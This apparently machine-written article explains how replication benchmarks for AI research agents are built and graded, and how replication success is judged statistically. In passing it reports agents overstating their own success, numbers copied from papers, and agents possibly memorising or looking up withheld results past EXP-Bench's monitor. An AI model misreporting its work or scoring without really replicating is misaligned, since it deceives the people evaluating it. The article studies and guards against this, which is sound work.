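# Designing replication benchmarks for AI research agents

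## What replication benchmarks are and the terms they use

A replication benchmark is a test in which an AI agent tries to obtain the result of a published machine learning paper again. The agent is a language model that repeatedly sends commands to a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. The original is the published paper, or the particular result in it that the agent is trying to obtain. Builders of these benchmarks collect originals (20 in one well-known case, 100 in another), run the agent on each, and report how often it succeeds, though most of the difficulty is in defining success.

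### One attempt from start to finish

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark, built from 100 papers published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. One of these papers, SharpZO, presents a method that uses few computing resources to adapt a model that handles both images and text to a new task.

Before any agent starts, the builders choose a target claim, the one statement they will use to judge the attempt. They look for the cheapest experiment in the paper that still establishes its central finding, because papers usually emphasize results from their largest model, which could be very expensive to repeat. For SharpZO, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a standard set of satellite images, with a specified model and 16 training examples per category.

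The agent then receives the paper's text and supplement, links to any code, data and trained model weights the authors released, and the target claim. The claim leaves out the exact settings of the experiment. The agent also gets a workspace on a computing cluster and a budget of time on GPUs, the processors that train such models. Nobody has prepared the software, so the agent installs what the paper needs, resolves conflicts between packages, debugs, and decides how much GPU time to book and when. It then hands in a report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it thinks the result replicated.

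A judge, which is another language model, reads the logs and saved outputs, traces every reported number back to the run that produced it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and a number copied from the paper scores zero. The agent's own opinion of whether it succeeded does not affect the score, and these opinions were unreliable. Across 400 pairings of agent and paper, the agents claimed 128 successes and the judge confirmed 73. The errors went in both directions: one agent claimed 43 successes and was credited with 10, while another claimed 19 and was credited with 27.

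### Reruns, reimplementations and the official vocabulary

A replication is any attempt to obtain a paper's result again. A rerun is a replication that runs the authors' released code. In a reimplementation, the agent writes the code from the paper's description. CORE-Bench is a rerun benchmark. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* explains that the benchmark's makers first reproduced 90 papers by hand from the authors' code and data. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents reimplement 20 papers.

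Salunkhe and colleagues put both kinds in one benchmark and grouped papers by what their authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had code, data and trained weights available. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model with the authors' code, and 15% when there was no code. These rates are for four fairly cheap models with one attempt per paper; the builders left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The papers in the three groups also differ in other ways, so missing code probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

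Rerunning a paper's code and reimplementing its method test different things. Edward Raff, in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), argues that a paper is supposed to distil what its authors learned, so if nobody can get the result without their code, the paper may have failed to capture what mattered. The code may also contain a bug that improves the result, which a rerun would repeat but a reimplementation might expose.

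Official definitions don't follow this distinction. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, had adopted nearly the opposite usage for its article badges in 2016, with "replication" for using the authors' artifacts and "reproduction" for building new ones. The society's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to match other fields.

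Even after the swap, the ACM's definitions differ from the National Academies'. In machine learning, an agent reimplementing a paper ordinarily writes its own code and runs it on the same public dataset the paper used. Under the ACM's current definitions, this is closest to replication, because the agent developed the code independently. Under the National Academies' definitions, it is not quite reproducibility, because the code is new, and it is not replicability, because the data are old. Raff calls it "independent reproducibility". Readers comparing two benchmarks will therefore learn more from what the agent ran than from which of the two words is in the title.

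### Why builders want them

The first reason is to measure how far AI can carry out AI research. Much of that research consists of installing software, debugging it and running experiments, and a published result provides a known answer to check against, which original research lacks. Salunkhe and colleagues contrast replication with systems that write whole research manuscripts, which people have mostly evaluated by reviewing the text. In one case they cite, language models gave a set of generated papers 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. A replication at least ends in a number, and whether that number came from a real run is a matter of fact.

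Checking also matters more as agents do more of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

The other reason is that much of the existing literature has never been checked. In the classic study, Raff tried over about eight years to implement machine learning algorithms from scratch. Excluding papers where he had looked at the authors' code or knew the authors personally, he reproduced 162 of 255 (63.5%). He acknowledges that this is one person's record. He could not reproduce any of the Bayesian papers he tried, which he attributes to his own background, and he treats the overall figure as a lower bound. He emailed questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22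 of the 26 whose authors answered but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Some of that gap may reflect which authors answer email, but much of what he needed to reproduce the papers was evidently missing from them.

Later estimates vary widely. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited papers, excluded eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22. They fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that had shared both code and data, compared with 33% of those that had shared only data. These percentages are rough because the sample was small.

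Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The embrace of open science*, estimated that the reproducibility of conference papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They ran none of the experiments, and instead applied success rates from earlier work to the documentation of 56,800 papers. The estimate assumes that shared code helps reproduction about as much now as it did in the earlier work, and there is some reason to doubt this. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers and found that 87 had released code, but their auditing agent could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8.

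Agents have since made large-scale attempts practical. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a public challenge called *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants pointed coding agents at papers from ICML, another large conference, and published logbooks for an automated judge to check. According to a summary of Abid's report, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the judge verified at least one claim in 51% of 2,226 papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced.

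SAI, a company that reviews research with AI, had agents try to reproduce the claims in the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had picked for oral presentation. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that SAI completed 105 papers and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in 8 of them. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also gives 8, but out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims.

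Raff counted papers and worked from the text with as much patience as he had, while SAI counted claims, worked from released code, and often stopped early, so comparing their figures doesn't show that machine learning got worse after Raff. A sizeable part of the apparent failure in SAI's results came from incomplete checking. 机器之心 reports that SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper, and that this median rose to between 42% and 50% once SAI excluded experiments that its agents never ran, cut short, or lacked the hardware for.

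### Results that move by themselves

A replication can also miss the published number when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats an older one by 2.0 accuracy points, a lead called the effect size. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing only the seed changes the lead. Five seeds might give leads of 1.2, 2.9, 1.8, 2.6 and 1.5 points, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one run from the mean) of about 0.7.

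Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true mean, and a confidence interval measures how rough. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. Here, dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five and multiplying by 2.78, the factor for five runs, gives 2.0 ± 0.9, or 1.1 to 2.9 points. This interval is for the average over many seeds. Single runs vary more, so an agent that trained once and found a lead of 0.9 points would have little reason to conclude that the paper is wrong.

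Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For example, one method might have a true lead of 1.0 point over another, while the measured lead varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1.0. A test with the conventional 5% false-positive rate would detect that lead about 17% of the time with one seed, 52% with four and 85% with nine. An agent that runs only one seed, perhaps to save its budget, will usually fail to find clear evidence of a real effect of this size.

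Regression toward the mean makes the problem worse. Suppose, with the same numbers, that many teams each run the experiment once and publish only if the lead reaches 2.0. About 16% of them will publish, and their published leads will average roughly 2.5 points, even though no team cheated. The true lead is still 1.0, so careful replications will average 1.0, and 84% of single runs will fall short of the 2.0 that every published run reached. A benchmark builder who believed the published average would think that one seed gives a 70% chance of detecting the effect, when the real chance is 17%. The same bias arises in machine learning papers whenever authors report the best of several runs or reviewers prefer large gains.

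### Four places to look for the fault

When an attempt fails, the cause may be the agent, the paper, the environment or the grader. *RECLAIM* has examples of each.

Salunkhe and colleagues found that the agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 cases, was to implement the method from the paper's description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46 cases, the agent ran the wrong experiment. The benchmark is designed to detect failures like these.

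For seven papers, the released model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the text, so an agent could follow either source correctly and still be wrong. 机器之心 describes a starker case from SAI's audit, in which a paper promoted its method for training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but 6.31% had been trained in the released model.

The environment is the hardware, installed software, network access and time available to the agent. Five of one agent's eight installation failures on papers with full releases were caused by packages that had no prebuilt version for the cluster's type of processor. A stronger agent found the same packages missing and in one case rebuilt the package from source, so even these failures were due partly to the agent. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had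 an agent check 133 tables and figures before publication. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required no action from the authors. Private data or an experiment too long for the conference's budget can stop a check even when nothing is wrong with the paper. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a clarification or repair.

Graders make errors too. *RECLAIM*'s judge agreed with human graders at an F1 of 0.82 on which runs had reproduced their target (F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses successes or counts failures as successes). That is decent agreement, but some runs still get the wrong verdict. Dong and colleagues report that in the ICML challenge, the organisers had to withdraw a finding that a paper was wrong after noticing that the replication had compared running times in different units. The agent or its user had made the mistake, and the checking missed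 it. Abid also counts 242 papers on which independent teams got conflicting results.

A single success rate adds all of this together. The hardest failures to explain are the 76 runs in which the agent ran the right experiment properly but got a result outside the permitted distance from the published number. They make up almost a quarter of the runs that failed to reproduce their target. Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot tell agent error from seed and hardware variation in these runs, because no human had reproduced the papers on the same cluster. The National Academies likewise say that in science generally, a failed replication calls for further investigation to find its source, which takes time and money.

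Builders can do some of that investigating in advance, when they design the benchmark. They first choose the papers and fix the claim to be replicated. They need a rule for deciding whether a result has been replicated, which researchers in large replication projects in psychology and the social sciences argued over for more than a decade. They also need a pass mark that allows for the noise in machine learning results. Then they decide how closely an attempt must follow the original, what to do about conditions that the authors never reported but that change the result, and how to treat papers that are unclear or wrong. For grading, they decide how to handle partial credit and how far to trust the judge. They then consider how an agent might score without replicating anything, and finally what can be concluded about the agent from its score.

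## Choosing papers and fixing the claim to be replicated

Benchmark builders create tasks by sampling papers, checking which artifacts exist, choosing one target claim per paper, estimating the compute needed to replicate it, and fixing these choices before any agent runs. They fix the choices in advance because a builder who has already seen the attempts could unintentionally favor claims that some agent happened to get right. The earlier steps get less attention, but they determine which papers the success rate covers.

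### From 3,414 papers to 100

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues started with 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that had public preprints and drew 1,000 at random. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.7, a fairly cheap language model, read each paper, wrote down its central claim, proposed a target, and searched for code, data and trained weights. An artifact counted as available only if the agent could reach it, which ruled out code that was promised but not released and data behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request.

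The agent completed these checks for 687 papers, and the other 313 dropped out. This could bias the sample if papers with scattered or badly documented artifacts are harder to check. Salunkhe and colleagues then removed papers without experiments and papers whose missing artifacts made replication impossible, which left 620. They sorted these by released artifacts into three tiers:

- **Run:** code, data and weights (33% of the 687 papers).
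- **Retrain:** no weights (44%).
- **Reimplement:** no code, but public data (13%).

From the 620 they took a pool of 200, split equally across the tiers, and people looked at the evidence behind every judgment about availability. Failing to find code is weak evidence that none exists, so a stronger model searched the web again for code for the Reimplement papers. They also removed papers that depended on a paid AI service. The final 100 has 34 Run papers and 33 in each of the other tiers.

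Tiers of equal size make comparisons between them more precise, but the overall success rate no longer represents NeurIPS papers as a whole. The distortion is small here. The best agent reproduced 27% of the 100 papers, and weighting its results by each tier's share of the 687 papers gives about 30%.

The builders also estimated how many hours each target would take on one H100, a common data-centre GPU. Only 20 of the 100 papers reported enough to take the figure directly, and the builders worked out the rest from details such as model size. They set a limit of 96 hours, sorted papers into bands by estimated GPU-hours, and gave agents 8, 32 or 96 hours depending on the band. Within each band they took the papers needing the fewest GPU-hours first. But they reserved places for the longer bands, so the median paper in the pool of 200 needed 14.8 GPU-hours, compared with about 4 among all eligible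 papers.

### Pinning one number

Each target is the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For each one, the frozen record lists the configuration, the dataset, the metric, the published value, and whether the agent must come close to that value, clear a threshold or beat a rival method. These entries have to be consistent with each other. For example, an average over 19 benchmarks can't be the published value for a configuration that runs only one of them.

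In *SharpZO*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt CLIP, an image-and-text model, without backpropagation, the memory-intensive calculation normally used to work out how to adjust a model during training. They tested the method on 11 tasks and claim an average gain of up to 7% over the best other methods that avoid backpropagation. RECLAIM's target is the result on just one of those tasks, 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT. Yang and colleagues report that this run took 12.7 minutes on one A100, an older GPU that RECLAIM's builders count as 0.32 of an H100. The run therefore needs about 0.07 H100-hours, and the smallest budget is 8, so an agent has more than 100 times the compute it needs.

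The builders withhold the frozen configuration, so the agent has to work out the CLIP version, the number of training examples and the optimizer settings from the paper. But the 290 lines of task instructions include a lot of practical advice, such as running the authors' scripts instead of rewriting them.

Withholding the configuration works only if the frozen record agrees with everything else the agent is told, and in at least one case it didn't. For CQ-DINO, an object-detection method, the strongest agent evaluated the released model and got 46.3%, exactly the published figure. The judge gave it 4 out of 10 because the frozen configuration described the training run behind that model, which made 24 passes through the training data. The agent never saw that configuration, and it had been instructed to evaluate a released model and not retrain it when that evaluation was the paper's headline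 result. The builders had also estimated the task at 0.64 GPU-hours, which could hardly cover the training, so the fault seems to lie more in the record than in the agent.

If the paper directly contradicts the frozen target, the builders allow the judge to follow the paper, but the judge must note the change for a person to review.

### Success by tier

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) |
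|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% |

In the bottom row, Run and Retrain are almost level, and three of the four agents did slightly better on Retrain. Even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap between those two tiers could be due to chance. The headline figures of 41%, 27% and 15% suggest a steady decline as authors release less, but they come from taking the best agent in each column.

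One possible reason is that the tiers are less distinct than their names suggest. Seven of the 33 Retrain papers have compute estimates that round to zero, including small numerical experiments such as measuring the bias of a statistical estimator. SharpZO is in the Run tier, but an agent still has to do the tuning. The builders cite the weights of CLIP, the base model, but under their own instructions a base model alone shouldn't count as released weights.

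The drop at Reimplement is better supported, since every agent had its lowest success rate there. But Reimplement papers also take more compute to replicate. The builders estimate that the Run targets need about 143 GPU-hours in total, the Retrain targets 381 and the Reimplement targets 630. Eight of the 12 papers in the highest compute band are Reimplement papers and none are Run papers, so it is hard to separate the effect of missing code from that of a bigger experiment.

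Agents used only 18.5% of the available GPU time. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute isn't what limits replication, which seems right in the sense that most failed attempts ended with budget left. But running the 12 targets in the compute-heavy band once per agent would take about 2,590 GPU-hours by the builders' estimates, and the agents used only about 290. Unless the estimates are much too high, most of these 48 attempts never ran the full experiment. Only 1 succeeded, which reflects agents getting stuck or giving up more than their ability to replicate a large experiment once it is running.

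These rates are rough. With one run on each of 34 papers, a success rate of 41% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 58%. The table also leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini, so it doesn't measure what the strongest agents can do.

### Other ways to set how much the agent gets

RECLAIM's builders let each paper's authors decide how much the agent receives. Other builders decide this themselves by removing part of a paper or its code. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between how easy an attempt is to evaluate and how faithfully the task measures replication.

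Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built AutoExperiment by deleting functions, which are self-contained blocks of code, from the working code of four papers. They remove between one and five functions at a time, from a set of 85 that average 26 lines each. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. Every result must be within 5% of the original code's output. Using that output as the target, instead of the published number, removes many causes of mismatch other than the agent's own mistakes. To save time, the researchers shortened some training runs after checking that the short versions still separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

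Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two, and most models were close to zero by the time five were missing. Much of this drop comes from having to get more functions right in the same task, although Kim and colleagues take it as a sign of how quickly the task gets harder as it approaches full replication. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, and the chances are independent, it will get two right about 13% of the time.

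The easiest tasks may test replication very little. With one function missing, GPT-4o often did fairly well without access to the paper, so the surrounding code must reveal much of the answer. The paper became more useful as more functions were removed. But even the hardest tasks have only five functions missing, which is far less work than writing an experiment from scratch.

AutoExperiment also gives some idea of how much a single run can understate what an agent can do. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks on a single try and 48.2% when the best of five tries counted. Kim and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are out of date, though the design may not be.

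For Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers, Falck and colleagues black out one results figure in a paper and ask the agent to produce it again. The agent has an hour and one-seventh of a GPU, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment. A language model finds and redacts the figures, so getting several tasks from one paper takes little work, though people inspect every task. Falck and colleagues wanted many tasks because they use most of them to train an agent. The redaction leaves the paper's text in place, and the agent has internet access, so it may be able to find the original figure online.

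*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) withholds the paper from the agent and provides a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. A monitor reads the agent's logs to check that it didn't open the paper. The benchmark has 461 tasks from 51 papers. Average scores on separate parts of the work, such as design or code, reached 20% to 35%, but the best system got everything right, including code that ran, on only 0.5% of the tasks checked.

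This setup tests experimental design as much as replication. The judge compares the agent's design with the original one, so an agent that chose a different but reasonable experiment could lose marks. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than one from AutoExperiment, where the missing code has a definite purpose.

### Which papers get left out

Many benchmark builders keep only papers whose code is public and runs. AutoExperiment's four papers passed an unusually strict version of this filter. Its builders had reproduced the results with the original code, other people had already replicated the papers in a public challenge, and the code was well documented and closely matched the text. If an agent fails to replicate such a paper, the fault is very likely the agent's. Salunkhe and colleagues don't have this assurance, so they can't explain why agents did everything properly in some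 runs and still missed the target.

Requiring code that runs as released would remove the hard cases, including all of RECLAIM's Reimplement papers, where agents do worst, and papers whose code is public but broken. One of these is TabDPT, a model for tabular data, whose released evaluation script crashed on five of 72 classification datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the skill that replication needs by tracing the crash, patching the script, and getting all four published values to within 0.002.

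RECLAIM leaves out papers that need closed data, a paid AI service or more than 96 GPU-hours. The last two criteria probably exclude work on the largest language models more often than most other work. RECLAIM's success rates cover only moderately sized experiments with open data, from one conference in one year.

Some benchmark designers also select for well-known papers. Kon and colleagues picked papers partly by citations and by how popular their code was on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Falck and colleagues chose well-known papers because human experts find attempts at them easier to rate. Both choices are sensible for grading, and popular code is more likely to work. But a language model has probably seen more discussion of a famous paper, and more copies of its code, than of an ordinary one. EXP-Bench's monitor can detect an agent opening the paper but not remembering it. The very low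 scores on complete tasks suggest that memory alone was rarely enough for the agents of 2025 to finish a task, though it may matter more for an agent that can already do the engineering.

A random sample of recent papers, like RECLAIM's, reduces this problem but does not remove it. All four agents were released after the papers and may have been trained on their code. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that this is less likely for Reimplement papers, which have no official code to memorise. If so, some of the drop at that tier could come from agents having less memorised code to draw on, as well as more code to write. They plan to rebuild the benchmark each year from new conferences, which would help if agents attempt the papers before new models are trained on them.

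The last filter selects an experiment within the paper. Taking the cheapest one that supports a claim keeps costs down, but it may support much less than the authors claimed. SharpZO's main claim is that it beats other methods that avoid backpropagation, but an agent can reach the target of 79.42% on EuroSAT without running any of them. If a rival method did equally well in the same setup, RECLAIM would still count the paper as reproduced. For TTPL, a method for finding short routes, the target is routes 3.25% longer than the best ones. The paper reports that result with one component switched off. With that component on, the figure is 2.86%.

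Compute limits don't always force this choice. Running SharpZO and one rival on all 11 tasks would take 22 runs, and the 8-hour budget would cover them even if the average run took five times as long as the one on EuroSAT. Running both methods on EuroSAT alone would take less time and would at least test whether SharpZO has a lead. RECLAIM's format already allows such comparisons, since 21 of its 100 targets require the agent to beat a baseline.

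## How replication projects decide whether a result held up

Once a benchmark's builders have chosen a target claim, they need a success criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the agent's number replicates the published one. Psychologists and social scientists have proposed many. In *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025) examined 49 large replication projects and 97 methods papers and found 50 criteria. They cite a review of 50 psychology replications published in 2013, in which 44 teams judged success by whether both studies led to the same conclusion about statistical significance. A later review, of replications published in 2018 and 2019 in economics, education, psychology, health sciences and biomedicine, found that methods varied widely and that most teams compared effect sizes.

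The choice of rule can change the verdict even when nobody disputes the data.

### One pair of studies, several verdicts

Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.40 between sleep and memory, and another team repeats it with 150 people and finds 0.15. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Sampling error in correlations is awkward to work with directly, so statisticians convert them to another scale with Fisher's transformation:

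$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale, a study with n participants has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of $s = 1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The original has $z_1 = 0.424$ and $s_1 = 0.146$, and the replication has $z_2 = 0.151$ and $s_2 = 0.0825$.

One common rule requires the replication to be statistically significant in the same direction as the original. It passes if $z_2/s_2$ is above 1.96, which is equivalent to a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true correlation is zero.) Here the ratio is 1.83 and p is 0.067, so the replication fails. A replication with the same correlation of 0.15 in 172 people would have passed.

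Under another rule, the replication passes if the original's effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, $z_2 \pm 1.96\,s_2$. On the correlation scale that interval runs from −0.01 to 0.30, so 0.40 is outside and the replication fails again. This rule treats 0.40 as exact, although it comes from only 50 people. Some projects also use the reverse rule, under which the replication's effect must lie inside the original's interval. That interval runs from 0.14 to 0.61, so 0.15 just passes.

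A prediction interval allows for the error in both studies:

$$z_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

If both teams sampled from the same population, about 95% of replications should fall inside intervals built this way. Here the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.64, and the replication falls inside it, so it passes. Spence and Stanley (2016) point out in *Prediction Interval* that replicators can calculate the interval before collecting data, because the formula requires only the original effect and the two sample sizes.

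Researchers can also pool the studies, weighting each by its precision:

$$\bar z = \frac{(n_1-3)\,z_1+(n_2-3)\,z_2}{(n_1-3)+(n_2-3)}$$

This gives $\bar z = 0.217$ with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{194}$, or 0.072. The pooled correlation is 0.21, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.34. The interval excludes zero, so the replication passes.

*Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) proposes a test of whether the original study could have detected an effect as small as the one the replicators found. The test starts from the effect that the original had only a 33% chance of detecting. For a study of 50 people this is $1.52/\sqrt{47} = 0.222$, or a correlation of 0.22. A one-sided test then checks whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller than that. In the invented pair it isn't (p = 0.20), so the replicators have not shown that the effect was too small for the original study to detect.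 Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that a p-value above 0.05 isn't enough to call a replication a failure, because the replication may be too noisy. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a stricter version, in which a replication supports the original only if its effect is both significant and large enough for the original to have detected. The invented pair doesn't pass this version.

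The replication Bayes factor compares two explanations of the replication's result. One is that the true effect is zero. The other is that the effect is roughly what the original study indicated, with all the uncertainty the original left. Using a normal approximation, and assuming no prior knowledge before the original, the factor is

$$BF = \frac{N(z_2;\ z_1,\ s_1^2+s_2^2)}{N(z_2;\ 0,\ s_2^2)}$$

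where N(x; m, v) is the height at x of a bell curve with mean m and variance v. For this pair the factor is 0.63/0.90, or 0.70. The replication's result is therefore about 1.4 times as probable if there is no effect. That is very weak evidence, but if the pass mark is 1, the replication fails.

Finally, the replication's effect can be divided by the original's. The replication's correlation is 0.15/0.40, or 38%, of the original's. A squared correlation gives the share of variation that the two variables have in common, and on that scale the replication's effect is 14% of the original's. Neither ratio has a natural pass mark for deciding whether a result held up.

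All of these results are compatible with the view that sleep and memory are probably correlated, but less strongly than the original study suggested. The rules differ only in whether that counts as a replication.

### How sample size affects the verdict

The rules disagree partly because they handle imprecise studies differently. Small replications tend to miss statistical significance even when the effect is real. If the true correlation were 0.15, a replication with 150 people would reach significance only about 45% of the time.

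Imprecise original results are very hard to contradict with a prediction interval. If the replicators had recruited a million people and still found 0.15, the interval would have shrunk only to the original's confidence interval, which starts at 0.14, and the replication would still have passed. When the two studies are the same size, a replication that finds zero correlation passes if the original's p-value was above about 0.006. Many published results have p-values in that range.

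The pooling and small telescopes tests can be even easier to pass. Suppose the second team had also recruited 50 people and found no correlation at all. The pooled estimate would still be significant (p = 0.04), entirely because of the original result. The small telescopes test would also fail to show that the effect was too small for the original study to detect (p = 0.06). Simonsohn would call such a replication too noisy to settle the matter, but a project that sorts every result into success or failure could count it as a success.

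Large samples in both studies can solve this problem, but only if they are very large. Hedges and Schauer show that a test of whether two studies found the same effect has less power than either study had to detect the effect. In the invented pair, if the true correlation were 0.40, the original had an 83% chance of detecting it and the replication had more than 99%. But if the true correlation were 0.40 in the original and zero in the replication, a test of the difference would detect it only about 71% of the time. Hedges and Schauer conclude that one replication usually can't settle the question unless both studies have unusually high power, such as 98%.

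### The Open Science Collaboration's 100 studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. The 270 contributors chose from a restricted pool of articles, to limit how much they could select results they doubted. By default they repeated the last experiment in each article, and they picked one key result before collecting data. They used the original materials when they could get them and asked the original authors to review their plans. On average, the replications had 92% power to detect the effects the original studies had reported.

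Of the 97 original studies with positive results, 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, the collaboration would have expected about 89 to do so. 47% of the replications passed the confidence interval rule, and the replication teams judged that 39% had replicated. Of the estimates that pooled original and replication data, 68% were significant. The average correlation fell from 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications.

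Part of the spread comes from counting different studies. The significance rate covers 97 studies and the interval rate 95, but the collaboration could calculate a pooled estimate for only 75. The rest comes from differences between the rules, each of which has weaknesses. The collaboration noted that a replication with p = 0.06 fails the significance rule but might not differ meaningfully from the original, that a result near zero can pass the interval rule if it is imprecise enough, and that the pooled estimates are too high if journals published mainly the studies that happened to find large effects.

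News coverage mostly reported the 36%.

### What rate should anyone have expected?

In March 2016, Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the collaboration's data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They argued partly that many replications had departed from the original procedures. Their statistical argument starts from the fair point that a success rate means little unless we know what rate to expect if every original finding were true.

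Gilbert and colleagues said that sampling error alone should make 5% of replications fall outside the original's confidence interval. They argued that the real figure should be much higher, because the replications also differed from the originals in participants and methods. To estimate it, they used Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had each tried to repeat the same 16 studies, giving 574 replications. They treated each laboratory's result as an original and counted how many of the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval. Only 65.5% did. They concluded that even if all 100 psychology findings were true, more than 34 replications should have failed by chance.

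Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* that the 5% was wrong. The 95% applies to the true effect, and an interval is less likely to contain another study's estimate because that estimate has its own sampling error. If two studies of equal size measure the same effect, each one's estimate falls inside the other's interval only about 83% of the time. The collaboration had actually checked whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's interval, and the expected rate for that rule across its studies was 78.5%.

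A larger replication has a narrower interval, so it is more likely to fail this rule even when the original is correct. In the invented pair, where the replication is three times the size of the original, the expected pass rate is only 67%.

Anderson and colleagues compared the 78.5% with the actual rate of 47.4%. But the collaboration had calculated 78.5% for a subset of 73 studies, and only 41.1% of those passed, so the gap that sampling error can't explain is wider than the reply made it seem.

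They also objected to using Many Labs as a yardstick for several reasons. In comparisons between laboratories, the second result is larger in about half of the misses, whereas only 5% of the collaboration's replications had intervals entirely above the original effect. Many Labs results also varied most between laboratories for the largest effects, so the 65.5% figure may exaggerate how much small effects should vary.

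Of the collaboration's replications, 83% found smaller effects than the originals, as one would expect if selective publication had inflated the original effects. Random differences between studies can explain why some replications missed, but they should push results up about as often as down, so they can't easily explain why nearly all the misses were in the same direction.

Gilbert and colleagues also argued that a single attempt per study is too weak a test. When Many Labs pooled its data, 85% of its studies replicated, but only 195 of the 574 individual laboratory results (34%) fell inside the original study's confidence interval. Anderson and colleagues answered that the 85% came from a small, hand-picked set of findings, and that only 30% replicated in a similar project, Many Labs 3, despite its very high power.

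Another problem with comparing 34% and 85% is that much of the gap probably reflects a change of rule rather than a gain in power. If the laboratories had been measuring the same effects as the originals, far more than 34% of their results should have landed inside the originals' intervals, even without pooling, so in many cases the effects must have been different. Pooling 36 laboratories gives a more precise estimate of the effect they found, but doesn't bring it closer to the original's. A pooled effect can therefore be clearly above zero and still far from the published one.

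Lakens (2016), a psychologist who commented on the dispute, thought that reporting the confidence interval measure had probably been a mistake, because it has no reliable benchmark and doesn't answer a meaningful question. That seems too harsh, since 78.5% is a usable benchmark if sampling error is the only source of variation. But Lakens was right that the number is easy to misread, since Gilbert and colleagues misread it.

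The two sides never fully agreed on what their exchange had settled. Anderson and colleagues wrote that optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were both possible but neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this as agreement that the data gave no grounds for pessimism. But they had argued for the optimistic conclusion, which Anderson and colleagues also rejected.

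### The same data with a prediction interval

Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, had already reanalysed the collaboration's results with prediction intervals. They could calculate an interval for 92 pairs of studies. The replication fell inside the interval in 70 pairs (76%) and above it in two more. They took this as grounds for optimism and said the 36% in the headlines rested on a misinterpretation.

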